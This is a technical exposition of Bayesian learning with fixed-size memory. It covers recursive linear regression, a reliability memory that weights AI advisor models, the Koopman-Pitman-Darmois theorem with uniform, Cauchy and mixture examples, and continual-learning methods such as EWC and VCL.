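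Adding the feature u² fixes the fit. One pass now adds (2, 0, 2)/σ² to q, and the weights tend to 0, 0 and 1. But the learner can't add this feature after discarding the data, because the larger model needs the sums of u³, u⁴ and u²y, which the straight-line learner didn't store. Outputs of 2/3 at all three points would have given the straight-line learner exactly the same Λ and q, so these stored values can't be used to distinguish a parabola from a flat line.

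Including every feature that might be useful quickly increases the storage required. With 10 raw inputs, a constant, the inputs themselves, and all their squares and pairwise products make 66 features and require about 2,300 stored numbers. With 100 inputs, they make 5,151 features and require about 13 million numbers. The choice of features also affects predictions where there are no data. For example, u² and |u| are equal at −1, 0 and 1, so a learner given u² and data only at those points becomes certain that the height at u = 0.5 is 0.25, even if the true function is |u| and the height is 0.5. ALPaCA, a meta-learning method, trains a neural network to supply the features before exact updating begins.

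### Which functions, and which beliefs

The likelihood allows only straight lines. No setting of the two weights describes the parabola, so no prior over them could have helped. The likelihood also assumes normal noise, which, as *Linear Models for Regression* points out, implies that the output's distribution has a single peak for any given input. If the same input produces 0 and 10 about equally often, the model will predict something near 5.

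A normal posterior also limits the shape of the learner's beliefs about the weights. Suppose an engineer knows that a sensor's slope is either 1 or −1, depending on its wiring, and thinks the two equally likely. The likelihood can describe both slopes, but a normal distribution cannot represent this belief because it has only one peak. With a N(0, 1) prior, unit noise and a reading of 0.5 at u = 1, the normal posterior peaks at a slope of 0.25, which the engineer knows is impossible. The correct posterior gives a slope of 1 a probability of 73%.

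The correct posterior needs no extra memory either, because the sums Σxxᵀ and Σxy are sufficient under any prior. The problem here is the normal prior, not the fixed-size summary.

A normal distribution can represent only linear dependence between weights. For the straight-line learner, an output of 3 at u = 1 implies that the intercept and slope add up to about 3, so if one is higher, the other must be lower by the same amount. A normal posterior can represent this relationship exactly. If the output were instead the product of two unknown quantities, an output of 6 would be compatible with 1 and 6, 2 and 3, or 3 and 2. These pairs lie on a curve, which no normal distribution can follow. The two sums would also no longer be sufficient, because the model would not be linear in its unknowns.

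### A memory for the reliability of AI advisors

*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) uses this posterior to decide which AI models to trust. A central language model can see the answers of six other models, its advisors, before giving its own. An advisor may be good at arithmetic and bad at science questions, so a single success count for each would be too crude.

The features come from the central model's internal representation of the question and of each candidate answer. The question's features go into a slot reserved for the source of the answer, so each source has its own weights on the question, while all sources share the weights on the answer's content. The target is 1 if the answer later proves correct and −1 if it proves wrong. With unit noise and a N(0, λ⁻¹I) prior, the memory consists of exactly the Λ and q above, which the system updates with the recursive formulas. The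 system estimates a new answer's reliability as the probability that a normal variable with mean μ and variance 1 + v is positive, where μ is the predicted target and v is its variance. Before any feedback, this probability is one half for every source.

The reliability estimates reduce the central model's attention to the words of less reliable advisors and help decide whether to consult at all. Let T be the highest reliability among the advisors and κ the estimated chance that the central model is right on its own. The system predicts that consulting will succeed with probability Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ), where ρ is the success rate with trustworthy advice and δ is the harm done by bad advice. A second Bayesian regression, with two weights, learns ρ and δ. If κ is 0.6, ρ is 0.8 and δ is 0.2, consulting raises the predicted chance of success when T is above 0.5.

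To test this, Feng and colleagues replaced a growing share of the advisors' answers with fluent wrong ones. On six harder benchmarks, the central model, Qwen3-14B, scored 66.5% alone. When it read the advisors' answers, it scored 69.8% with none replaced and 50.6% with all replaced. With the memory, it scored 76.1% and 68.6%, and the share of questions on which it consulted the advisors fell from 90% to 21%. Much of that robustness comes from being able to refuse advice, because a version that had the memory but always consulted dropped to 54.7%. The memory also helped a lead agent assign sub-tasks to workers. With a reliable checker of the workers' reports, the agent's task completion rate was 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points higher than with routing by success counts, depending on the lead model.

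The reliability estimates can be inaccurate even though the update is exact. When an advisor was wrong almost every time, its estimated reliability stayed near 20%. Feng and colleagues trace this to the likelihood, which treats a yes-or-no outcome as a number with unit noise. Even if the predicted target reaches −1 with no remaining uncertainty, the formula gives a reliability of about 16%. As with the parabola, the posterior is exact within a model that can't describe the data, though the problem is milder here.

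They also prove that the posterior is the same for every order of a fixed set of verified examples, because Λ and q are both sums. But the order of the questions can change what the examples are, and the proof does not cover that case. The inputs to the second regression are the values of T and κ that the memory held when each question came up, and these depend on what came before. In the worker experiment, only the workers that the lead agent called received feedback, so a different order of sub-tasks could have produced different evidence.

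### When a source changes

Feng and colleagues shuffled the questions within each group of benchmarks so that the memory could not exploit the order of the datasets. They also held the share of misleading answers constant within each run. The order of the questions therefore gave no information about reliability, which suits a memory that ignores order. They say that a reliability memory should adapt when its advisors change, but their tests varied reliability only between runs, so no advisor changed partway through.

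Suppose a source with one constant feature gives 1,000 right answers and then, after a bad software update, only wrong ones. With λ = 1, the first 100 wrong answers lower its estimated reliability only from 84% to 79%, and it takes 1,000 to lower it to one half. At that point the memory is identical to that of a source that gave 1,000 wrong answers and then 1,000 right ones, although anyone choosing an advisor today should treat the two differently. *Parameter Filter-based Event-triggered Learning* (2022) describes the same behaviour in recursive least squares, which eventually almost stops updating, and notes that this is desirable only if the weights are constant.

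The usual remedy is to multiply both sums by a factor slightly below 1 before adding each new example. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) does this in a system that chooses which language model answers each request, because providers can change their models without notice. The system keeps the two sums for each model, over 26 features, and uses a factor of 0.997, so an observation from 333 requests ago has 37% of its original weight. In the example above, this factor would bring the estimate for the failing source down to one half after about 220 wrong answers. The memory still has a fixed size, but its final state now depends on the order of the data and is no longer the posterior for constant regression weights. A Kalman filter also gives recent data more weight, but does so using an explicit model of how the regression weights drift.

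Forgetting has its own drawbacks. If no new examples bear on some combination of weights, the forgetting factor keeps discounting the old evidence about it, and *SIFt-RLS* (2024) warns that the uncertainty there may grow without bound. *PEARL* (2026), which concerns users whose preferences change in some respects but not others, argues that uniform forgetting discards valid evidence along with stale evidence, and proposes forgetting selectively. A learner could instead model reliability as a hidden state that changes over time, as *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) does, but that paper has to approximate the posterior over the model's parameters by repeated random sampling.

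There is little evidence on whether forgetting helps with AI advisors. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, built an earlier memory that does let old evidence decay, and tested it on streams in which the reliable source changed. When the change was strongest, the memory improved the accuracy of all five central models, in one case from 46% to 71%. When half of the history favoured the old source and half the new one, it lowered the accuracy of four of the five. The comparison was with models that had no memory, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the decay.

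Exact updating needs no decay to handle announced changes. BaRe-Mem gives each source its own slot, so a new version of an advisor could receive a new slot, much as the metal and plastic-coated drawing pins each had their own counts. The new version would start with fresh source weights, and the old evidence would stay intact in case the provider reversed the update. The only sign of an unannounced change is the order in which the errors arrive.

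## Uniform, Cauchy and mixture models: which families allow a summary of fixed size

The coin, the switchboard and the linear regression all have exponential-family likelihoods, so a few running sums can replace their data. Between 1934 and 1936, R. A. Fisher, Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and E. J. G. Pitman found that only exponential families have a summary of fixed size when the examples are conditionally i.i.d., the densities are smooth and the range of the data does not depend on the unknown quantity. The result is now named after all four. A family that breaks one of these conditions can have a summary of fixed size without being exponential.

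### The theorem and its conditions

Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, gives a modern statement. For n conditionally i.i.d. examples, each a single number, the conditions are:

- Every distribution in the family has a positive, continuous density on the same unbroken range, such as the whole line or one interval.
- The densities have bounded, continuous first derivatives in x, except perhaps at a few kinks.
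- Some continuous function S turns the n examples into k numbers, where k is less than n.
- S is a sufficient statistic for every possible sample, and not just for almost every one.

The family is then exponential, with a vector T(x) of at most k entries. If k = 1, the condition on derivatives is unnecessary.

These conditions need to hold for only one value of n. If a learner could compress a thousand examples into 999 numbers without loss, the family would be exponential, and 999 running sums and a count would be enough for a million examples. A family that satisfies the conditions on range and smoothness either has a summary that stops growing or needs at least n numbers for every n, so the summary cannot grow like the square root of n.

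When each example is a list of r numbers, the size of the summary, k, must still be less than the number of examples, n, not just less than nr. Dudley explains that some of the r numbers may be irrelevant. If only the first number in each list bears on the unknown quantity, the learner can drop the others and keep n numbers out of nr, whatever the family.

### Four contributions in three years

Führer (2019), in *Exponentielle Familien, Suffizienz und das Theorem von Darmois-Koopman-Pitman*, compares the original papers. Fisher derived a likelihood of the exponential form for one parameter in 1934 but attached no special importance to it. Darmois published the general formula without proof in 1935, in a report of less than two pages. Koopman had submitted *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic* (1936) a few weeks before Darmois presented that report, and seems not to have known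 of it. Koopman's paper contains a rigorous proof for analytic densities, which equal their own power series around each point. Pitman's paper, published in December 1936, was less formal but also covered distributions whose range depends on the parameter.

*A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) points out that Koopman and Pitman both assumed densities differentiable in the data and in the parameter. Much of the later work concerned how far that assumption could be relaxed.

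### Why a compressible sum forces the exponential form

Pick a reference value θ₀ and write

r_θ(x) = log p(x | θ) − log p(x | θ₀)

for the log-likelihood ratio of one example. For independent examples these ratios add. If S is sufficient, the total Σ r_θ(xᵢ) can depend on the data only through S, and this must hold for every θ at once.

Take two examples, x and y, and suppose S is a single number. In the plane of all pairs (x, y), S stays constant along curves, so r_θ(x) + r_θ(y) must also stay constant along them. A small step (dx, dy) along such a curve therefore satisfies r′_θ(x)dx + r′_θ(y)dy = 0. Writing this for two parameter values, with ratios r₁ and r₂, and eliminating dx and dy gives

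r′₂(x)/r′₁(x) = r′₂(y)/r′₁(y),

wherever the denominators are not zero. The left side depends only on x and the right side only on y. Since x and y can vary separately, both sides must equal a constant c, and integrating gives r₂(x) = c·r₁(x) + d. The same holds for every other parameter value, with its own c and d. So

p(x | θ) = p(x | θ₀) exp(c(θ)·r₁(x) + d(θ)),

which is an exponential family with T(x) = r₁(x).

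Koopman's proof for a summary S of k numbers uses k + 1 examples and k + 1 parameter values. If small changes in the examples could move the k + 1 log-likelihood ratio totals independently, nearby samples would all have different totals, and S would need a different value for each sample. But any continuous function from a region of k + 1 dimensions into k dimensions sends some different points to the same place. The totals therefore can't move independently, which forces one of the k + 1 log-likelihood ratios to be a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. At most k of the ratios are independent functions of x, and these supply the entries of T(x).

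The argument needs finite logarithms, so it breaks down when a likelihood can be zero. It also needs S to be continuous.

### Uniform waiting times: the maximum is enough

Suppose buses run every θ minutes, so a passenger who arrives at a random time has a wait that is uniform between 0 and θ. The density is 1/θ for waits below θ and 0 above. For n waits, the likelihood is θ⁻ⁿ if θ exceeds all of them, and 0 otherwise. The learner therefore needs only the longest wait and the number of waits.

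The conjugate prior here is the Pareto distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(−a−1) for θ above some minimum b. A wait of x adds 1 to a and replaces b with x if x is larger. Starting from a = 1 and b = 5, waits of 4, 7 and 2 minutes in any order give a = 4 and b = 7. The posterior probability that the buses run more than 10 minutes apart is then (7/10)⁴, or 24%. If the next wait lasts 12 minutes, b rises to 12 and the learner permanently rules out every shorter interval.

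In an exponential family, no finite amount of data can rule out a parameter value completely, because an exponential is never zero and so any example that is possible under one value is possible under all of them. The learner that stores the maximum can rule values out, so its model is not an exponential family, but it is still exact, uses a fixed amount of memory and ignores order, like the thermometer learner.

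Pitman worked out how far such cases extend, as Führer describes. If only one end of the range moves with the parameter, a sufficient summary must include the most extreme observation on that side. If both ends move, it must include both the minimum and the maximum. If the density also has an exponential form inside its moving range, the summary must include a running sum as well. Fixed limits add nothing to the summary. Cutting a normal distribution off at −20 and 40 degrees changes only the normalizing term A(θ), so the thermometer's sum and count would still be sufficient.

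A moving range can also make learning faster. Pitman looked at the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ, whose expected square measures how much the data say about θ. With a fixed range this grows in proportion to n. With a moving range it is

nI + n(n − 1)J²,

where I is the expected squared slope for one example and J is the expected slope, which is zero when the range is fixed. For the bus waits, I = 1/θ² and J = −1/θ, so the total is n²/θ². Accordingly, the longest of n waits falls short of θ by θ/(n + 1) on average, or 1% after 99 waits. The typical error of a normal mean shrinks only like 1/√n.

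### Cauchy readings: the learner must keep them all

The Cauchy distribution centred on θ has density 1/(π(1 + (x − θ)²)). The curve is bell-shaped, but its tails are so heavy that about 6% of readings fall more than 10 units from θ. The density is smooth and positive on the whole line and the family is not exponential, so by the theorem no continuous summary can be shorter than the data.

Suppose two readings, −3 and 3, come from a Cauchy distribution with centre θ and scale 1. Their likelihood is proportional to 1/(θ⁴ − 16θ² + 100). It has two peaks, at about ±2.83, where it is 2.8 times as high as at 0. One of the readings is probably far from θ, but we can't tell which one. Führer shows that for readings −x and x, the likelihood has a single peak at 0 if x is at most 1, and two peaks at ±√(x² − 1) if x is larger.

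Readings of −1 and 1 have the same sum and count as −3 and 3, so a normal learner with known noise would treat the two pairs alike. For the Cauchy learner, the likelihood from −1 and 1 is proportional to 1/(θ⁴ + 4), which has a single peak at 0, while the likelihood from −3 and 3 has two peaks. The difference continues to matter as more data arrive. If a third reading of 0 joins −3 and 3, it multiplies their likelihood by 1/(1 + θ²), which replaces the two peaks with a single one at 0.

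For this family there is a direct proof that nothing except order can go. Up to a constant factor, the reciprocal of the likelihood of n readings is the polynomial

(1 + (θ − x₁)²)(1 + (θ − x₂)²) ⋯ (1 + (θ − xₙ)²).

The denominator of the unit-scale Cauchy likelihood is a polynomial in θ whose only roots are the complex numbers xⱼ ± √−1. Anyone who knows the likelihood as a function of θ can therefore solve for these roots and recover every reading, though not the order in which the readings arrived. A sufficient statistic determines the likelihood up to a constant factor, so it must also determine the readings.

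This limit applies only to exact summaries. After a thousand Cauchy readings, the posterior is usually close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.045, which two numbers describe well. The theorem doesn't bound the error of such an approximation, which matters for Lee and colleagues' claim that forgetting is inevitable outside the exponential family. But the approximation can be poor early on. A learner that stored a normal distribution after every reading would have had to represent the two peaks at ±2.83 with a single peak.

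*Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem* (2022) takes another approach, replacing the ordinary likelihood with criteria from robust statistics. These criteria are designed to give estimates that a few extreme readings cannot distort, and under them certain power-law families have summaries of fixed size. For a Student distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails, two sums are enough under one such criterion, while the ordinary likelihood requires the whole sample. However, the two sums give a robust estimate, not the Bayesian posterior.

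### A mixture with unknown memberships

In a mixture model, each example comes from one of several component distributions, and the learner does not see which. Even if every component belongs to an exponential family, the mixture usually does not, because its density is a sum and the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms.

Suppose a sensor works half the time. When it works, its reading is normal with mean θ and variance 1. When it fails, the reading is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and nothing marks it as faulty. The likelihood of a reading x is proportional to

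exp(−(x − θ)²/2) + exp(−x²/2).

The likelihood of n readings is a product of n such sums. Multiplied out, it has 2ⁿ terms, one for each way of sorting the readings into genuine and faulty. With a N(0, 1) prior on θ, each term gives a normal posterior. For readings of 2 and 4 there are four:

| Genuine readings | Mean of θ | Variance of θ | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0.4% |
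| Only the 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.7% |
| Only the 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 14% |
| Both | 2 | 1/3 | 85% |

The exact posterior is the average of these four normal distributions, weighted by the last column. After 20 readings the average has about a million terms, and after 300 it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The list of conjugate posteriors grows exponentially, but a learner can avoid storing it by keeping the n readings and, for any θ of interest, multiplying the n sums without expanding them. However, because the density is smooth, positive everywhere and not of exponential-family form, the theorem rules out any continuous summary of fewer than n numbers.

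If the sensor flagged its faulty readings, the sum and count of the genuine ones would be enough. Nguyen, Forbes and McLachlan (2019), in *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models*, build on an algorithm that takes advantage of this, called online expectation–maximization, or online EM. For each new example, the algorithm uses its current parameter estimate to work out how likely each membership is. It then computes the expected sufficient statistics s̄, as though the example were split among the components in those proportions, and blends them into a running average:

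s ← s + γ(s̄ − s),

where γ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The new parameter estimate comes from s, so the memory stays fixed.

The algorithm produces a single estimate rather than a posterior. The convergence theorem that Nguyen and colleagues use guarantees only that, under certain conditions, the estimates approach the points where the expected log-likelihood has zero slope, and these need not be global maxima.

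The algorithm's estimate also depends on the order of the data. Suppose it starts from θ = 1 and gives the sensor's two readings equal weight in the average. If the 2 comes first, it counts as 82% genuine and the final estimate is 3.10. If the 4 comes first, the estimate jumps to 4, the 2 then counts as only 50% genuine, and the final estimate is 3.32. The exact posterior is the same in either order, so the approximation alone causes the difference.

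### Packing two numbers into one

Without some smoothness condition, counting the numbers in a summary would be meaningless. Dudley illustrates this by alternating the decimal digits of two numbers between 0 and 1. For example, 0.25 and 0.71 become 0.2751, from which both can be recovered. By repeating this process, a learner could store a million Cauchy readings as one real number.

This saves no memory on a real computer, because two eight-digit numbers become one sixteen-digit number. The theorem excludes the trick by requiring S to be continuous. Alternating digits is not continuous, because 0.4999 and 0.5000 are close together, but pairing each with 0.0000 gives 0.40909090 and 0.50000000. Continuity alone would not be enough. Dudley cites a 1964 result by J. L. Denny that a continuous function can turn any fixed number of real numbers into one and still keep almost all samples distinct.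 The theorem therefore also requires S to be sufficient for every sample, including those in the negligible set that such a function fails to keep distinct.

A gap in the range of the data allows a milder form of packing. In Dudley's example, each reading falls either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. One parameter governs how often the upper interval occurs, and another tilts the density within both intervals. The family is exponential with two entries in T(x), so the usual summary is two sums, the total of the readings and the number in the upper interval. For two readings, the total alone is enough because it also determines how many were in the upper interval. A total below 2 means neither was, a total between 2 and 4 means one was, and a total above 4 means both were. Moving the intervals further apart makes the total enough for more readings, which is why the theorem requires an unbroken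 range.

Hipp (1974), in *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families*, put the smoothness condition on the summary. Suppose all the distributions in a family have densities that are positive almost everywhere on the real line, and the summary reduces two or more observations to one number. If the summary is locally Lipschitz, meaning that within any small region its output changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in its input, it can be sufficient only if the family is exponential. The digit trick is not locally Lipschitz, since a tiny change in the input can make the output jump.

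Smoothness conditions on the densities matter too. The order statistics are the observations sorted by size, so they lose only the original order. According to Denny (1969), in *Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on the Dimension of Sufficient Statistics*, a theorem of Eugene Dynkin implies that if the densities have continuous derivatives and some sufficient statistic discards more than the order, then the family is exponential. Denny showed that this implication fails when the densities are only Lipschitz, even if the sufficient statistic is continuous. The result leaves open how much memory such a family could save in practice, since a summary can discard more than the order and still grow with the data.

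### Countable data and finite lists

Smoothness conditions don't help with counts, because functions of whole numbers have no derivatives and several counts can easily be packed into one number. For example, the pair (3, 5) can be stored as 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944 and recovered by factorizing. A useful theorem for such data therefore has to concern which samples a learner may treat as the same, not how many numbers it stores.

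Denny (1972), in *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families*, proved a result for models that give every value in a countable set a positive probability. If the family is not exponential, there is an infinite set of samples on which every sufficient statistic is one-to-one apart from reordering, so the learner can discard the order of those samples but nothing else. For example, a switchboard may alternate at random between a quiet rate and a busy one, both unknown. Its hourly counts then follow a mixture of two Poisson distributions, which is not an exponential family. The learner must keep infinitely many records distinct, however it encodes them, but Denny's result allows it to merge some samples outside the infinite set.

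When i.i.d. data can take only finitely many values, the number of times each value has occurred is always a sufficient summary of fixed size. For example, an engineer who rounds Cauchy readings to the nearest tenth and records anything beyond ±50 as ±50 needs only 1,001 counts. These counts give the exact posterior for the recorded values, so information is lost only in rounding and capping the readings.

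A finite list of hypotheses also guarantees a fixed memory, because the learner always stores and updates just one probability for each hypothesis. Suppose the Cauchy centre must be −3, 0 or 3, with equal prior probabilities. After readings of −3 and 3, the posterior probabilities are 42%, 16% and 42%. A third reading of 0 changes them to about 18%, 65% and 18%. The learner needs to keep only these three probabilities, not the readings, even though the full Cauchy family has no summary of fixed size.

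This is consistent with the theorem, because m distributions with the same range always form an exponential family. The entries of T(x) are the m − 1 log-likelihood ratios between the first distribution and each of the others.

One drawback is that the list can be very long, since a grid with 100 values for each of five unknown quantities has ten billion combinations. The true values may also fall between grid points. Finally, a learner that has discarded its data can't add a hypothesis later, for the same reason that the straight-line learner couldn't add the feature u².

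### Data that differ and data that interact

The classical theorem requires identically distributed examples, but scientists often estimate one quantity from several kinds of measurement. John Wentworth's post *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* extends the result to variables that are conditionally independent but follow different distributions. If a summary of D numbers is sufficient for n such variables, then all but at most D of them must fit a shared exponential form:

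p(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) ∝ exp(f(θ)·Σ gᵢ(xᵢ)) × (the likelihoods of the exceptions),

where the sum runs over the ordinary variables, f and gᵢ are vectors with at most D entries, and the factors left out are a normalizing term in θ and terms that depend only on the data.

The exceptions can have any likelihood, because the learner can store them. Suppose 1,000 temperature readings come from a thermometer with normal noise and two more come from an instrument with Cauchy noise. The learner can keep three numbers, the two Cauchy readings and the sum of the other 1,000. If all the readings had Cauchy noise, the learner would have to store all 1,002.

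If D numbers suffice, the formula holds. The converse is weaker, because the obvious summary when the formula holds can take 2D numbers, up to D for the sum and up to D for stored exceptions. The difference hardly matters when n is much larger than D. One reader of the post asked whether the sum alone was enough, and Wentworth agreed that in general it is not. The reader found it annoying that, unlike in the i.i.d. case, the formula does not show what the D-number summary looks like.

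Wentworth also treats causal models in which variables influence one another, provided the network of direct influences is sparse. Each variable then depends directly on only a few others, called its parents. The terms in the sum can involve a variable and its parents, much as the coin learner's counts involved each flip and the one before it. Up to D variables can be exceptions, and each can also make exceptions of its parents, its children, its children's other parents, and the children of all of these.

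If each variable has at most q parents, children and co-parents in total, there are fewer than q²D exceptions. Wentworth's example is a circuit of logic gates, each with two inputs and two outputs to other gates. Each gate then has two parents, two children and two co-parents, so q = 6 and there are fewer than 36D exceptions. With D = 10, fewer than 360 variables could be exceptional, even in a network of a million. But if one variable directly influences most of the others, its neighbourhood may cover nearly the whole network, and the theorem then puts almost no useful limit on the number of exceptions.

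For i.i.d. data there are no exceptions. Swapping any two variables leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so an exception could be swapped with an ordinary variable and must have the same form. This result covers a finite sample, but so did Koopman's original theorem, and so does Dudley's version. Wentworth presents the i.i.d. result as stronger by comparing it with the usual statement, which is for an infinite sequence. The extension to different distributions also has a precedent. Führer describes a 1963 paper by Edward Barankin and Ashok Maitra that proves a theorem for variables with different densities.

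Two readers of the post raised objections that match conditions in Dudley's statement. One pointed out that the range of the data must not vary with the parameter, giving the uniform distribution as a counterexample, and Wentworth accepted the correction. The other asked what "dimension" could mean when a one-to-one function can turn any list of numbers into a single number. Wentworth replied that the proof assumes differentiable functions, an assumption stated only in a companion post, and that a somewhat weaker condition would be enough.

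Wentworth is mainly interested in short summaries of large physical systems, which are rarely exact. He expects that a system with an approximately sufficient short summary would approximately fit the exponential form, apart from a few exceptions. He reasons that small violations of the assumptions in the theorem's proof should cause only small violations of its conclusion, but he gives no bound on the size of either. The Cauchy posterior shows why a bound would matter. After a thousand readings, two numbers describe the posterior well, but the density of a single reading is no closer to the exponential form than it was at the start.

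## Neural network weights: when the exact posterior cannot be stored

The data that train a neural network, like a set of Cauchy readings, have no known exact summary of fixed size. For example, a tiny network might predict an output y from an input u as a·tanh(bu) plus normal noise, where a and b are the unknown weights. The log-likelihood of an example then contains the term y·a·tanh(bu). In linear regression the corresponding term is yu·w, so the learner can keep a running sum of yu without knowing w. But tanh(bu) cannot be written as a function of u times a function of b. Each new input value brings in a new function of b, and no fixed list of running sums covers them all.

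With a finite list of hypotheses, the posterior would again fit in a fixed amount of memory. But a network with only 100 weights of 8 bits each has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible settings, and the learner would have to store a probability for each one.

Sequential methods therefore store an approximation of the posterior. Most of them come from research on *continual learning*, in which a network learns several tasks and loses access to each task's data before the next begins. Under ordinary training, each new task changes weights that the old tasks relied on, and accuracy on the old tasks collapses. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

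### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed an early Bayesian remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The network first learns task A in the ordinary way and reaches weights θ*. For each weight i, the method then computes the Fisher information Fᵢ, the average squared slope of the log-likelihood, which estimates how sharply performance falls when that weight moves. While learning task B, the network minimizes

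(loss on task B) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

The penalty holds the weights that mattered to task A close to their values in θ* and lets the rest move more freely. In Bayesian terms, it replaces the posterior after task A with a normal distribution that has mean θ* and a separate precision for each weight. Statisticians call a normal distribution fitted at the peak of a posterior in this way a *Laplace approximation*.

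This loses any other peaks and everything about the shape of the posterior far from θ*. It also loses the dependence between weights, which matters even in a linear model with two weights. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and each weight has a N(0, 1) prior. Task A has 100 examples with features (1, 1) and output 2, and task B has 100 examples with features (1, 0) and output 2. Weights of about 2 and 0 fit both tasks, and the exact learner finds them. After task A, a learner that stores a separate precision for each weight estimates each at about 1, with precision 101, and keeps no record that only their sum mattered. After task B its weights are about 1.5 and 1, so it predicts 2.5 on task A and 1.5 on task B.

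Storing one more number, the off-diagonal entry of the precision matrix, would have prevented this. But for a network with a million weights, the full matrix has half a trillion distinct entries.

Another error appears with the third task. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, points out that Kirkpatrick and colleagues seem to add a new penalty for each task and keep the old ones. But the weights after task B already reflect the penalty for task A, so task A counts twice. If the thermometer readings 2, 4 and 3 are treated as three tasks, with no prior, the estimate after the first two is 3. A single penalty centred on 3, with the weight of two readings, keeps the estimate at 3 after the last reading, which matches the batch answer. Separate penalties centred on 2 and on 3, each with the weight of one reading, give (2 + 3 + 3)/3, or 2.67.

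Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC by training a single network on ten Atari games in turn. The network learned to play several games with EWC and never more than one with ordinary training, but it did not match ten networks trained separately. To find out why, they added random noise to the weights of a network that had learned one game. Noise confined to directions that were irrelevant according to the Fisher information should have done no harm, but it did as much harm as noise scaled to the estimated uncertainty of each weight. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

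### Variational continual learning

In *Variational Continual Learning* (VCL), Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017) refit the whole distribution over the weights after each task. VCL stores a mean and a variance for every weight. When a new task arrives, it multiplies the stored Gaussian by the likelihood of the new data, as Bayes' rule requires. The product is no longer Gaussian, so VCL searches for the closest Gaussian q, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the product. That Gaussian becomes the prior for the next task.

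VCL's fit accounts for the loss over a region around the mean, whereas EWC uses the curvature at one point. VCL would be exact if the true posterior were always a Gaussian with independent weights. Otherwise, each refit discards some information about the posterior, and the errors can accumulate. In the two-weight example, VCL ends with the same wrong answer as EWC, because the closest Gaussian with independent weights keeps the right mean but only the diagonal of the precision matrix.

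Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on standard image tasks. In Permuted MNIST, each task scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits in a different fixed way. In Split MNIST, each task is to tell two digits apart, and Split notMNIST uses letters instead. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training. Diagonal Laplace propagation is close to Huszár's single-penalty version of EWC. Synaptic intelligence is another penalty method, which measures each weight's importance during training.

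| Method | Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | Split MNIST, 5 tasks | Split notMNIST, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Laplace propagation | 82% | 61.2% | 63% |
| EWC | 84% | 63.1% | 71% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 86% | 98.9% | 94% |
| VCL | 90% | 97.0% | 92.0% |
| VCL with some stored examples | 93% | 98.4% | 96% |

EWC did better on all three benchmarks than Laplace propagation, which avoids the double counting. Huszár had warned that tuning λ might hide the bias, but Laplace propagation also did worse on Permuted MNIST when λ was fixed at 1. Evidently, removing one error from a method that relies on several approximations does not always improve the result.

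The Split results also depend on giving the network a separate output layer, or *head*, for each task, and the test specified which head to use. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (Kessler, Cobb and colleagues, 2023) reports that VCL's accuracy on Split MNIST was only 33.0% when a network had to choose among all ten digits without a task label.

### A better posterior that still forgot

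Kessler and colleagues tested whether a more accurate posterior would prevent the forgetting. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples of the weights by simulating a particle that moves across the posterior. Given enough time, the samples follow the true posterior whatever its shape, even if it has several peaks or the weights depend on each other nonlinearly.

A set of samples can't serve directly as the next prior, because the sampler needs a density that it can evaluate and differentiate at any setting of the weights. They therefore fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples, and chose the number of components by how well the mixture predicted samples left out of the fit. The mixture became the prior for the next task, and they repeated the procedure. (They also tried normalizing flows, a more flexible kind of density model, but these were unstable.)

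The five tasks were deliberately easy. In each, the network had to separate two classes of points in a plane, and the boundary extended further from left to right with each task. The network had two layers and ten hidden units. For each task, 20 sampling chains were run, with the first 1,000 steps of each discarded and the next 10,000 kept. The whole experiment was repeated with ten random seeds.

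The network reached 100% test accuracy when it learned all five tasks together, but it forgot the earlier tasks when it learned them in sequence. In sequence, it did little better than VCL with one head, and clearly worse than VCL with a head for each task. A second set of five tasks gave similar results. Kessler and colleagues infer that separate heads, not the posterior, had preserved the old knowledge in VCL.

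They attribute the forgetting to the mixture of Gaussians. The chains had converged, and weights drawn from the mixture performed as well on the current task as the original samples did. But the mixture gave too little probability to regions of weight space required for the next task. Testing on the current task could not have revealed this, because a mixture can omit half of the suitable weights and still perform perfectly with the other half. The experiment doesn't show that exact inference causes forgetting, because only the first task's samples came from a true posterior, and every later round started from an approximate prior.

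In another experiment, Kessler and colleagues used exact updates instead of an approximation. A learner with a normal prior and known noise estimates a single mean from 110 readings around −1, followed by 110 around 1. It ends near 0, which is wrong for both groups. With 20 readings in the first group and 200 in the second, it ends near 0.8. They describe this as forgetting caused by a misspecified model, since one mean cannot represent two groups.

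Joint training separates the two kinds of failure. The network could solve all five tasks when trained on them together, so its failure in sequence came from the approximation. The single-mean learner gives the same poor answer when trained on the pooled readings, so its failure comes entirely from the model, and "forgetting" is an odd word for it. As Kessler and colleagues note, however, this check requires data from every task in advance.

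Their own proposal, ProtoCL, replaces the posterior over network weights with exact Gaussian posteriors over the average position of each class in the output of an encoder, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers. It also stores 200 examples per task and replays them as the encoder continues to train. It scored 93.7% on Split MNIST when choosing among all ten digits, compared with 53.0% for VCL with stored examples. On a benchmark with 100 classes of small photographs, it scored only 24.0%, still above the 20.0% of the best earlier Bayesian method they tested.

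### Is forgetting inevitable?

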